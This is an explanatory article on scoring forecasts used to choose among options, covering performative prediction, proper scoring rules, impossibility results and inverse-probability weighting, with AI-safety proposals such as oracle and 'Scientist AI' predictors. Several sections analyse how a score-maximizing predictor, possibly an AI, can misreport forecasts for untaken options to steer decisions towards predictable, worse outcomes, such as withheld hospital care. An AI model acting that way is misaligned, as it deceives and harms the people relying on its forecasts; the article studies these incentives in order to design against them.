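# Zero-sum scoring of forecasts used to choose among options

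## Asking a predictor what would happen under each option

Zero-sum scoring is a way of scoring two or more forecasters against each other, so that whatever one gains the others lose. Hudson (2025) proposed it in *Joint Scoring Rules* for people who use forecasts to choose between options. They can only ever check the forecast for the option they take.

Suppose a company wants to invest in either solar or wind energy and asks an expert how likely each investment is to make a profit. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, use this case and set out the expert's answer as a table:

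| | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Each row is a conditional forecast, a probability distribution over the outcomes if the company takes the option on the left. If the company believes the table, it invests in solar. It then finds out whether solar made a profit, but never what would have happened with wind.

The company in this story is the decision maker, the person or system that reads the forecasts and picks an option. The expert is the predictor, which may be a human or an AI system. The theory assumes that the predictor cares only about its own expected score. A decision rule is the procedure that turns the reported forecasts into a choice. The simplest is the max rule, which picks the option whose forecast the decision maker likes best. Hudson assumes only that the decision maker can rank any two distributions over outcomes and that the rankings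 don't run in a circle.

When there are several predictors, one predictor's best report can depend on what the others report. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing only its own. With a single predictor, an equilibrium is a report that no other report beats.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The company could have asked the simpler question of whether it will make a profit next year. But the answer might influence its investment decision, and therefore its profit. A prediction that changes the outcome it is about is called performative. Such a prediction may make itself come true or, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, make itself wrong. For example, inflation forecasts change what consumers buy, and crime forecasts change where the police go.

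The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this effect invalidated economic forecasts altogether, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field. But in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast matches the outcome it causes.

Real decisions often do jump, however. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 70% lowers the true risk to 20%, and any forecast of 70% or below leaves it at 90%. A predictor optimized for accuracy reports exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, so these patients are left with the higher risk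 of death.

The hospital can avoid this problem by asking for two numbers, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. The correct answers are 20% and 90%, whatever the hospital then does. The forecast affects the patient only through the hospital's decision about extra care, and each number already assumes a particular decision, so the forecast cannot change either probability.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) proved that, if all one knows is which things can cause which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist exactly when the response blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome, including indirect routes through a hidden cause that the response and the outcome share. For example, if patients read their own forecasts and lost heart, the forecasts could affect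 outcomes without going through the hospital's decision, and a correct forecast would no longer be guaranteed to exist. Vague options cause a similar problem. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying which dish to assume, so the forecast can still influence the choice of dish.

### Strictly proper scoring rules

The decision maker needs a way to reward good forecasts. A scoring rule *S* takes a forecast and the outcome that followed and returns a number, which can be thought of as the predictor's reward. Let *p* be the reported distribution, *pᵢ* the probability it gives to outcome *i*, and *q* the distribution the predictor believes. The predictor's expected score is the average of *S*(*p*, *i*) over the outcomes, weighted by *q*.

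Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if reporting the true belief maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A flat fee of $5 is proper, as Chen and colleagues note, because the expert loses nothing by being honest, but it gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

Two strictly proper rules come up again and again:

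- Logarithmic: S(*p*, *i*) = ln *pᵢ*
- Quadratic: S(*p*, *i*) = 2*pᵢ* − (*p₁*² + *p₂*² + … + *pₙ*²)

The logarithmic rule is the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Its scores are zero or negative, and a predictor that gave the actual outcome zero probability scores minus infinity. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, developers use this score with the sign reversed as the loss for training large language models. The quadratic rule never goes below −1. With two outcomes, it is a rescaled Brier score, which is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

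It takes one line of calculus to see that the logarithmic rule rewards honesty. Let there be two outcomes, success and failure, and let *q* and *p* now stand for the believed and the reported probability of success. The expected score is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

If a predictor believes the probability of success is *q* and reports *p*, the slope of its expected log score in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The slope is zero only at *p* = *q*, positive below *q* and negative above it, so the honest report has a higher expected score than any other. For example, a predictor that believes the chance of success is 25% expects a score of −0.562 if it reports 25%, −0.693 if it reports 50%, and −0.655 if it reports 10%.

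Reporting the true probabilities also maximizes the expected score under the quadratic rule. The expected score equals the sum of the squared true probabilities minus the sum of the squared errors in the report. The predictor controls only the errors, so it does best by making them zero.

Both arguments hold *q* fixed: they assume that the report has no effect on how likely the outcome is.

### Why predictable outcomes score higher

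Strict properness settles which report is best for a given belief. It does not make all beliefs equally profitable. The honest expected score is what a predictor expects when it reports what it believes, and it depends on how predictable the outcome is:

| Chance of success | Logarithmic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 25% | −0.562 | 0.625 |
| 10% | −0.325 | 0.820 |

In an example that Othman and Sandholm introduced in 2010, option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25. Later papers have kept these numbers. A decision maker who wants success should choose A, but an honest predictor expects a better score if the decision maker chooses B, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's.

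Boeken and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the expected Brier score into two parts. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first part is the forecaster's error, which honesty removes. The second is the variance of the outcome, which remains however good the forecaster is. This variance is 0.25 for option A and 0.1875 for option B.

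This is a feature of strictly proper rules in general. For any fixed report, the expected score is a linear function of the true probability. An honest report earns the highest expected score at each probability, so the honest expected score follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which curves upward. Gneiting and Raftery's characterization theorem, which Oesterheld and colleagues restate, shows that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function, and that this function is the honest expected score. If the rule also treats success and failure alike, the function is symmetric around 50%, so it is lowest there and rises towards certainty on either side.

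A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's weather cannot change it, but one whose forecast affects the outcome can score better by pushing that outcome towards certainty. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) analysed a simple case in which the true probability moves part of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. Suppose an event starts at 25% and its probability moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, with no penalty for being caught misreporting, Chan's formula gives a best report of about 17%, which lowers the event's probability to 23%. The forecaster gives up a little accuracy to make the event rarer and so easier to predict. Chan proved that under any strictly proper scoring rule, this kind of drift makes some dishonest report better than the honest one, unless the event starts at 50% or is already certain to happen or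 not happen.

### Scores that ignore which outcomes are good

Both rules above are symmetric, so relabelling the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest predictor's expected score is −0.325 whether the chance of success is 90% or 10%.

Hudson wants this because a rule that gave higher scores for good outcomes would need a list of which outcomes are good and how good each one is. People find it very hard to write down everything they value, and researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, regard this as one of their central difficulties. A symmetric rule needs no such list, because the designer rewards accuracy and the decision maker supplies the values when picking a row from the table. This choice can still be hard when the outcomes are complicated, since the decision maker has to compare whole distributions.

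Because the score is symmetric, it gives a predictor no reason to prefer a good outcome to a bad one. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and in their model three forecasts match the risk they cause: 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected logarithmic score is −0.673 for a forecast of 60% and −0.325 for either 10% or 90%. The predictor therefore does better with either extreme than with 60%, and it scores the same at 10%, where the bank probably survives, as at 90%, where it probably fails.

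### From decision markets to AI systems that only predict

On April 25, 1996, the economist Robin Hanson first posted the idea of collecting a forecast for each option and then acting on the forecasts, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). His version was a decision market, a speculative market whose prices estimate what would follow from each possible decision. His 1999 article on decision markets did not analyse the traders' incentives. Serious work on those incentives began with Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper.

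A second line of work came from AI safety. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed "oracle AI", a very capable system that answers questions and makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own in the world. The idea is attractive because people could use the system's knowledge and still make the decisions themselves. A strictly proper scoring rule looks like the obvious training objective for such a system, but performative prediction is a clear concern.

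Researchers are still pursuing this proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (February 2025), describes a "Scientist AI" whose only actions would be to compute probabilities for answers to questions. That June, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build such a system, according to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026).

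Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that training on human text teaches a system to imitate human drives, and that rewarding it for pleasing people teaches it to steer them. Their predictor would instead learn to estimate how probable a statement is, given the evidence. One use would be as a guardrail for other software. For each action the software proposes, the predictor would estimate the probability of specific harms if the action is taken and if nothing is done. The system would not take the action if it looked too much more dangerous than doing nothing.

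Bengio and colleagues also discuss performative prediction. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own published answers, but the designers must never use those effects to train it or to choose between versions of it, so that no training signal would favour one consequence over another. If several forecasts would each come true once published, separate code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

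Careful training may not be enough to stop a predictor from exploiting its influence. Hudson lists several ways in which this could happen even though nobody trained the predictor to do it. The system might search through possible reports for the one with the highest expected score, and market competition might favour systems that do so. Or a system might learn to maximize its score on historical data, where it has no influence, and continue to do so in a setting where it does. Bengio and colleagues' rules forbid developers to select a predictor for its effects. They also offer a probability bound for the case where a goal arises by accident inside the network, but the bound is small only if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training does not happen to favour them. Scoring-rule theorists start from the more pessimistic assumption that the predictor does aim to maximize its own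 expected score, and they look for a rule under which an honest report still achieves that.

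## Why a lone predictor misreports options that will not be taken

Asking for one forecast per option stops a forecast from changing its own outcome. But the forecasts still determine which option the decision maker takes. A predictor can therefore raise its score by forecasting accurately or by steering the decision maker towards an option that is easy to forecast.

Take again the example in which option A succeeds with probability 50% and option B with probability 25%. The decision maker wants success, follows the max rule and pays by the logarithmic score. The predictor knows all this and considers three possible reports:

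| Report for A | Report for B | Option taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.693 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.562 |
| 50% (true) | 51% (false) | B | −0.703 |

Understating A pays. The predictor gains 0.131, while the decision maker's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. Any report for A below 25% works equally well, because the decision maker never takes A and so never tests that forecast. Overstating B also gets B chosen, but then B's results count against the inflated forecast, and the predictor ends up with less than it would get by being honest. (Othman and Sandholm's paper prints the first two scores as 0.7 and 0.756, because they used base-10 logarithms and added 1.)

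Keeping records does not expose the lie. If the decision maker faces the same choice 100 times and takes B every time, B succeeds about 25 times, as the predictor said it would. The predictor looks calibrated, and the records contain no outcomes for A.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a similar difficulty in politics. A government makes decisions, an opposition recommends alternatives, and the public sees only the results of what the government did. If both sides back the option they think best, no amount of this data can show whether the opposition's advice would have worked out better. The public can design a scoring test that identifies the better-informed side if both sides care only about passing it and choose at the same time. But Babichenko proved that with two options, no such test can also guarantee more welfare than tossing a coin, which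 achieves half of what the best decisions would bring.

### The hospital that withholds treatment

Hudson's intensive care unit faces the same problem when it asks for the risk of death without extra care (90%) and with it (20%) and intends to do whatever gives the lower risk. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest predictor expects these scores:

- Without extra care: 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325
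- With extra care: 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 = −0.500

The predictor scores better if the hospital withholds the extra care. As Hudson points out, its best report is a 90% risk of death without the care and any risk above 90% with it. The hospital concludes that the care would do harm, and about 90 of every 100 such patients die, instead of the 20 who would have died with it.

The predictor's best single forecast, 70%, has an expected score of −0.441. Asking for two forecasts raises the expected score to −0.325 but does not help the patients, who get no extra care either way.

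As long as the hospital withholds the extra care, the forecast for that care has no effect on the score. The predictor can therefore pick whichever false number the hospital is most likely to accept, such as 91%. It does not need to claim that extra care raises the risk of death, which a doctor might find hard to believe.

### More options and more outcomes

A longer list of options can make this problem worse. With two outcomes, the most predictable option on any list is either the most likely to succeed or the least likely. Suppose five options succeed with probabilities of 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. An honest predictor expects a log score of −0.673 if the decision maker takes the best option and −0.325 if it takes the worst, so the predictor steers the decision maker towards the worst.

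When there are many possible outcomes, the gap can be much larger. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends one option and forecasts the outcome of that option only. The best option could lead to any of *m* outcomes with equal probability, and another option is certain to lead to a bad one. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/*m* for the best option (0.1 with ten outcomes) and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad option and forecasts its outcome perfectly. The expert can still give a false recommendation even though the decision maker never asks it to forecast the rejected options.

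Hudson mentions the most extreme version of this worry, which is that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

### What Othman and Sandholm proved

The logarithmic and quadratic rules both fail, and Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule works when a single predictor advises a decision maker who follows the max rule. Their argument starts with a more basic limit that applies to all deterministic decision rules, meaning rules that always lead to the same choice when the forecasts are the same.

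Under a deterministic decision rule, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for every option. To see why, consider two tables of forecasts:

| | Option A succeeds | Option B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Table 2 | 50% | 10% |

The decision maker takes A on either table. A predictor that believes Table 1 and one that believes Table 2 disagree about B, but both expect A to succeed half the time, so they agree on how much reporting each table would earn. If honesty were strictly best, the first would expect to earn more by reporting Table 1, and the second by reporting Table 2. Because they agree on what each report earns, honesty can't be strictly best for both.

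For any deterministic rule, there are two tables of forecasts that lead to the same choice and differ only in what they forecast for options not chosen. Suppose there are two options and each forecast can take one of three values, which makes nine possible tables. The rule must choose the same option for at least five of them. That option has only three possible forecasts, so at least two of the five tables have the same forecast for it and differ only on the other option.

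Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended this result to decision rules that choose partly at random. If a rule sometimes gives an option zero probability, and the forecast for that option can change without affecting the choice, no scoring rule makes honest reporting strictly best.

#### A weaker goal

The decision maker could live with this limit. It mainly needs to take the right option and to have an accurate forecast for that option. Othman and Sandholm therefore defined a weaker goal and called it quasi-strictly proper. In the version that Chen and Kash use, a scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for a given decision rule if it meets two conditions:

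- No report has a higher expected score than the honest one.
- Any report that misstates the option it leads to has a strictly lower expected score than the honest one.

This still permits some lies. A predictor that believes Table 1 may submit Table 2, since the decision maker takes A anyway and the forecast for A is correct. But it does not permit the lie in the running example. Reporting A at 20% leads the decision maker to B, and the forecast for B is true, so the second condition does not rule out this lie, but the first does because −0.562 is higher than −0.693.

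Chen and Kash changed the original definition because of ties. Suppose both options succeed with probability 50% and the predictor reports 40% for the first and 50% for the second. The decision maker takes the second option, which is as good as the first, and has an accurate forecast for it. Under the original definition, this harmless report counted as a failure of the scoring rule.

#### Why symmetric rules fall short

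Suppose a scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for the max rule, and let *h*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest predictor when the option taken succeeds with probability *p*.

The forecasts for the other options cannot affect this score. The two predictors above agree on what each table earns, so if neither can gain by submitting the other's table, both tables must earn the same score. The decision maker therefore can't solve the problem with a formula that also uses the untested forecasts, for example by adding a bonus for high ones.

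Next, *h* has to rise with the chance of success. Suppose one option succeeds with probability *p* and another with a lower probability *r*. An honest predictor expects a score of *h*(*p*). It could instead report the better option as worse than *r*, tell the truth about the other, and expect *h*(*r*). Honesty is at least as good as this lie only if *h*(*p*) is at least *h*(*r*), so *h* can't fall as the chance of success rises. It can't stay level either, because a rule that makes honesty strictly best for the option taken has a strictly convex *h*, which has no flat stretches.

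A symmetric rule, however, treats success and failure alike, so *h*(*p*) = *h*(1 − *p*). This makes *h* the same for an option with a 25% chance of success as for one with a 75% chance. But a rule that is quasi-strictly proper for the max rule must have a higher *h* at 75%, so no symmetric rule qualifies.

If the decision maker drops strictness and requires only that lying never raise the predictor's expected score, a symmetric rule is possible, but *h* must be constant, which in effect makes the rule a flat fee.

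The argument also works for more than two outcomes, provided that very small changes in the probabilities don't reverse the decision maker's preferences. Suppose one investment has a 60% chance of a profit, a 30% chance of breaking even and a 10% chance of a loss, while another has a 10% chance of a profit and a 60% chance of a loss. Under a symmetric scoring rule, honest forecasts for the two have the same expected score, which is −0.898 with the logarithmic rule. If the bad investment becomes slightly worse, with an 8% chance of a profit and a 62% chance of a loss, its outcome is easier to predict. Its expected score rises to −0.860, so the predictor now prefers it to the good investment.

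Chen and Kash also worked out which decision rules fit a given score. If a decision maker ranks options by some strictly convex function of their forecasts, a scoring rule that is quasi-strictly proper for that ranking can be built from the same function. One of their examples, which they call strange, is to choose the option whose chance of success is farthest from 50%. This is the rule that suits the ordinary quadratic and logarithmic scores when there are two outcomes. Under a symmetric score, a predictor therefore has good reason to be honest with someone who wants the most predictable option, but most decision makers want something else.

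The theorem still stands. Della Penna's *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on paying AI systems and other advisers for written advice, treats it as a known limit and lists several ways around it. The decision maker can choose partly at random, score the predictor on a substitute outcome that is observable whichever option is taken, or score several predictors against each other. Othman and Sandholm themselves found a rule that works by giving up symmetry, so that the predictor earns more when the option taken is more likely to succeed.

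### When honesty still pays

The theorem shows only that a symmetric rule fails for some beliefs. In the solar and wind example, solar makes a profit with probability 2/3 and wind with probability 2/5. An honest predictor's expected log score is −0.637 if the company chooses solar and −0.673 if it chooses wind. The company and the predictor both prefer solar, so the predictor has no reason to misreport.

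With two options and two outcomes, a predictor scored by a symmetric rule can do no better than report honestly if the two chances of success add up to at least 100%. If they add up to less, the worse option's chance of success is farther from 50% than the better one's, and the predictor can gain by steering the choice towards the worse option. The sum is about 107% for solar and wind, but only 75% for options A and B. In the hospital, the chance of survival is 80% with extra care and 10% without, so the sum is 90%. If extra care reduced the risk of death to 5% instead of 20%, the sum would be 105%. The predictor would then expect a score of −0.199 with extra care and −0.325 without it, and would report both risks truthfully.

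With more than two options, the same test applies to the highest and lowest chances of success. If each option's chance were drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%, an honest report would be optimal half the time, regardless of the number of options. But a decision maker can't use the test to tell whether a particular report is trustworthy, because the test requires the probabilities the decision maker is asking for.

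A decision maker who knows that the predictor prefers predictable options might instead try to correct for the predictor's lie by taking whichever option it rates lower. In the running example, a predictor that expects this can truthfully report A at 50% and B at 25%, and the decision maker takes B even though A is better. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considered this kind of second-guessing for experts with a personal interest in the decision, and concluded that it would generally leave the decision maker unsure what the expert believed.

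### When the predictor does not know what the decision maker wants

To steer a decision, the predictor has to know how the decision maker will react. Chen and Kash assume that the predictor knows the decision rule, but lying becomes risky if it doesn't.

Suppose the predictor in the running example thinks the decision maker is equally likely to want success or failure. If it falsely reports A's chance of success as 20% and the decision maker wants failure, A looks like the better choice, with an 80% chance of failing. The decision maker then takes A, and the false forecast is scored, with an expected score of −0.916. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected score is −0.739 for this report and −0.628 for an honest one. Honesty is strictly best here because, whatever the predictor reports, each option has an even chance of being taken and scored, unless the two forecasts are tied.

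The protection disappears well before the predictor is certain that the decision maker wants success. Once the predictor thinks the chance of this is above about 62%, it can expect a better score from some lie than from an honest report. Just above that point, the best lie is to report about a 34% chance of success for both options, with B very slightly higher. This gets B chosen if the decision maker wants success, and limits the predictor's loss if the decision maker doesn't.

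In most real decisions, the predictor can easily do better than 62%. Anyone can guess that a hospital wants its patients to live and a company wants a profit. Keeping a decision maker's unusual preferences secret might help, but a capable predictor could still learn them from past choices.

### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

An honest predictor can also give a wrong forecast for A. If it sincerely believes that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker takes B, never finds out about the mistake, and can't distinguish it from the lie. But honest mistakes can go in either direction, and they become rarer as the predictor improves. The lie always favours the more predictable option, and a better predictor is better at it, because it has to know roughly how likely each option is to succeed to tell which one to favour. Replacing a predictor with a more capable one could therefore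 lead to worse decisions.

The lie also differs from an ordinary conflict of interest, such as the one in Boutilier's main example. A small-town mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

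But the mayor can check this forecast wherever the ceremony takes place, because it will either rain or not. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% and the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 50%. Under the Brier score, exaggerating to just above 50% lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.04, so the forecaster does it only if the kickback is worth more than that. Boutilier proposes paying compensation that, added to the forecaster's private benefit from the decision, makes the total behave like a proper score. The mayor can do this exactly only by knowing how large the private benefit is. If the mayor knows it only roughly, Boutilier shows how to put a limit on how far the forecaster will stray from the truth.

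The predictor in the running example has no outside interest in whether the decision maker takes A or B. It prefers B only because it is paid for accuracy and B gives it a better score, so vetting predictors for outside interests would not help.

Paying more for accuracy would not help either. Della Penna shows that larger payments can outweigh any outside interest of limited size, as long as the payments already reward honesty. The mayor could therefore counter the kickback by making the loss from a bad forecast larger than anything the hall's owner would offer. But in the choice between A and B, the predictor already expects a better score from lying. If the decision maker multiplies every score by ten, the predictor expects −6.93 for honesty and −5.62 for the lie, so its gain from lying is also ten times as large.

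## Trying every option with some probability

The predictor can safely understate option A because the decision maker then never takes it. If the decision maker sometimes takes the option that looks worse, every forecast has some chance of being tested. But the score must also change, or the predictor can still gain by lying.

### Exploration without a new score

Suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. If a predictor falsely reports A at 20% and the decision maker happens to take A, the false forecast has an expected log score of −0.916. But this happens too rarely to deter the lie, which has an expected score of −0.566 overall, compared with −0.692 for an honest report. Othman and Sandholm had already noted in 2010 that adding a small probability to each option does not help.

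Lying stops helping the predictor if the decision maker takes the worse-looking option often enough. The smallest lie that makes B look better is to report A at just under 25%. Compared with honesty, this raises the predictor's score by 0.131 when the decision maker takes the better-looking option and lowers it by 0.275 when the decision maker takes the other. The two effects balance when the decision maker takes the worse-looking option about 32% of the time. At that rate, the predictor can still gain by reporting about 33% for both options, with B very slightly higher. No lie helps once the rate reaches about 38%, but by then the decision maker's chance of success has fallen from 50% to about 41%.

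The hospital from the earlier example would have to withhold the extra care from about 12% of the patients it believes would benefit. Out of every 1,000 such patients, about 85 more would die than if all of them got the care.

These thresholds assume that the decision maker favours the option with the better forecast. Boeken and colleagues proved that if the decision maker may respond to forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts, even when every option always has some chance of being chosen. For example, a decision maker might take B 99% of the time when its forecast is at least 30%, and A 99% of the time otherwise. The predictor then does better by overstating B at 30% (−0.570) than by being honest (−0.692), even though the decision maker almost always takes B and so tests the false forecast.

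### Dividing by the probability of the choice

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, completed the repair in 2011. The decision maker gives every option a positive probability, draws one, and divides the predictor's score by the probability of the option drawn, which is called inverse-probability weighting. If the option had a 1% chance, the score is multiplied by 100.

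To see why it works, let *dₐ* be the probability that the decision maker takes option *a*, and let *Eₐ* be the ordinary expected score of the predictor's forecast for that option, given what the predictor believes. The weighted score has the expected value

Σ *dₐ* × (*Eₐ* / *dₐ*) = Σ *Eₐ*,

where both sums run over all the options. The predictor can still change the probabilities *dₐ* by misreporting, but they cancel, so it has nothing to gain from changing them. What remains is a sum of separate scores, one per option, as if the decision maker could take every option and check every forecast. If the ordinary rule is strictly proper, the predictor maximizes each term, and therefore the sum, only by reporting what it believes about every option.

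In the running example, weighting reverses the ranking of honesty and the lie:

| Report for A | No exploration | 1% exploration, unweighted | 1% exploration, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | −0.693 | −0.692 | −1.255 |
| 20% (false) | −0.562 | −0.566 | −1.479 |

The weighted figures would be the same at any exploration rate above zero, so the decision maker can take the best option with a probability as close to 100% as it likes. Unweighted exploration does not allow this.

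In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's midterm. If some questions are more likely to be graded than others, students will study for those and neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and weighting it in inverse proportion to that chance, so that a question with a 10% chance counts ten times as much as usual. A student's expected grade is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

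### Why every option needs a chance

A decision rule has full support if it gives every option a positive probability, whatever the forecasts are. Weighting requires full support because it divides by these probabilities. Chen and colleagues proved that any other scheme also requires full support if honesty is to be strictly best for each of several experts, regardless of how the final decision turns out.

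Their proof works like the earlier one with two tables of forecasts. If some set of final forecasts leaves an option with no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from every report, so honesty can't be strictly best for both. Chen and colleagues also showed that every scheme that works has the same basic form, in which the part of the score that depends on the outcome is divided by the probability of the choice.

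There is a small exception when a single expert advises the decision maker. In an example from Chen and Kash, the decision maker takes each option with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. If the expert honestly reports 50% for A and 25% for B, the decision maker takes A two thirds of the time and B one third. An option with a forecast of exactly 0% is never taken, so the rule lacks full support, but Chen and Kash still found a score that makes honesty strictly best. The exception is of little use for ruling out bad options, because for any forecast under which an option is never taken, there must be another forecast, arbitrarily close to it, under which every option has some chance of being taken.

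The same rule fails when several traders revise a shared forecast in turn and each receives its own score minus the score of the forecast it replaced. Suppose the market forecast is 80% for one option and 70% for the other, and a new trader agrees with both numbers. The trader should leave them unchanged, but if it reports 75% for both, the decision maker chooses evenly between the options. The trader's expected score then falls by 0.005 and that of the forecast it replaced falls by 0.010, so the trader gains 0.005 by removing the information the decision maker needs. No later trader with the same beliefs has a reason to restore it. Inverse-probability weighting prevents this because neither the trader's expected score nor that of the earlier forecast then depends on the decision.

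### Having to take bad options

Full support requires the decision maker to sometimes take an option it believes to be worse. With weighting and 1% exploration, the chance of success in the running example falls only from 50% to 49.75%. In the hospital, however, about 7 more patients in every 1,000 would die. A lower exploration rate would reduce that number, but a hospital might still refuse on principle to withhold treatment from anyone by lottery.

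For some options, no probability seems acceptable. Few people would accept even a small chance of human extinction to get better forecasts. Leaving such options out of the draw gives the predictor a new way to steer the decision, because the forecasts determine which options look disastrous.

Suppose the decision maker excludes any option with a reported chance of success below 5%. Under the weighted logarithmic rule, each option in the draw adds a negative amount to the expected score, so the predictor gains when good options are excluded. If it reports a 1% chance of success for A, the decision maker is certain to choose B, and the predictor's expected score rises from −1.255 to −0.562.

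Under the quadratic rule, each honestly forecast option adds a positive amount to the expected score, so the predictor instead has a reason to make terrible options look acceptable. An option with a true 1% chance of success adds nothing if the decision maker excludes it. If the predictor reports 5%, the option enters the draw and adds about 0.977 to the expected score. The decision maker can randomize among only the acceptable options when two predictors are scored against each other, but not with a lone predictor under these rules.

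### Keeping the promise

The decision maker makes the draw after reading the forecasts. By then, the promise to explore has already influenced the forecasts. If the draw selects B, the decision maker can double its chance of success by ignoring the draw and taking A.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this in a 2011 paper with a project manager who must hire one of two developers and asks experts how likely each is to finish on time. To get honest answers, the manager must be willing to sometimes hire the slower developer. Chen and colleagues conclude that such a commitment is not credible, because managers prefer faster developers, and that decision markets probably need a more credible design before anyone can use them in practice.

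A predictor that expects the decision maker to break the promise can again lie about A without risk. But it does not need to trust the promise completely. In the running example, suppose the decision maker announces 1% exploration and weights the scores accordingly, but the predictor suspects that the decision maker will ignore some unwelcome draws and take the better-looking option instead. Honesty is still best as long as the predictor thinks the decision maker will respect at least about 61% of those draws. In the hospital example, about 14% is enough. The two treatments lead to very different results, so a lie that reverses their order has to be large, and it lowers the predictor's expected score considerably even if the hospital rarely tests it.

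Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker does not have to fix its decision rule in advance, because the experts only need to believe that every option will have some chance of being chosen and that the score will reflect that chance. The decision maker can read the final forecasts, choose any probabilities above zero, and weight the score by those probabilities. It can therefore wait to see which option looks terrible before giving it a very small probability.

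This helps with the design of the draw, but the decision maker still has to follow the result. A predictor that has seen it ignore past draws will not believe the next announcement, and a very capable predictor may foresee this without having seen any. The decision maker can make the promise believable by handing the decision to an automatic procedure that nobody can overrule after the draw. In an AI system, one module could suggest options, another forecast their results, and a third compare the forecasts and make the draw. People would then have to accept in advance that they can't intervene, which is hardest when the stakes are high.

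### Large scores and uncertain probabilities

Weighting keeps the expected score moderate but makes some individual scores extreme. In the running example with 1% exploration, the decision maker usually takes A, and an honest predictor scores about −0.70 whether A succeeds or fails. If the decision maker draws B and B succeeds, the predictor scores 100 × ln 0.25, or about −139.

When scores are paid in money, the decision maker needs a budget that covers the worst case. Chen and colleagues showed that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the smallest probability of choosing any option approaches zero, and they worked out how much exploration a given budget requires. For each option, the smallest probability that keeps payments within budget is the largest payment the decision maker might owe under the ordinary score, divided by the budget. The decision maker can give any remaining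 probability to its favourite option.

Suppose there are ten options, and the largest ordinary payment for each is $100. With a budget of $5,000, every option needs at least a 2% chance, which leaves 82% for the favourite. A budget of $50,000 raises this to 98.2%. With less than $1,000, the minimum probabilities add up to more than 100%, so the scheme is unaffordable.

Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance mechanism that moves this risk from the market's creator to a third party that cares only about average returns. Traders in this market buy and sell securities instead of submitting forecasts, and expect the same payoff as they would under the corresponding scoring rule. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, also work on replacing the scoring rule with tradable securities, which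 many traders find more familiar.

The decision maker must also know the probabilities it divides by. This is easy if a computer makes the draw, but a person who sometimes follows a hunch may not know how likely each choice was. Suppose the real chance of taking the worse-looking option is 1% and the decision maker divides by 2%. The rare test then counts only half as much as it should, and in the running example some lies again have a higher expected score than honesty.

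Past choices provide an estimate of the probabilities, but the inverse of a good estimate does not on average equal the inverse of the true probability. Boeken and colleagues proved in 2025 that weighting also works in their more general model of forecasts that affect outcomes, but they say it is unclear whether an estimate without this bias exists.

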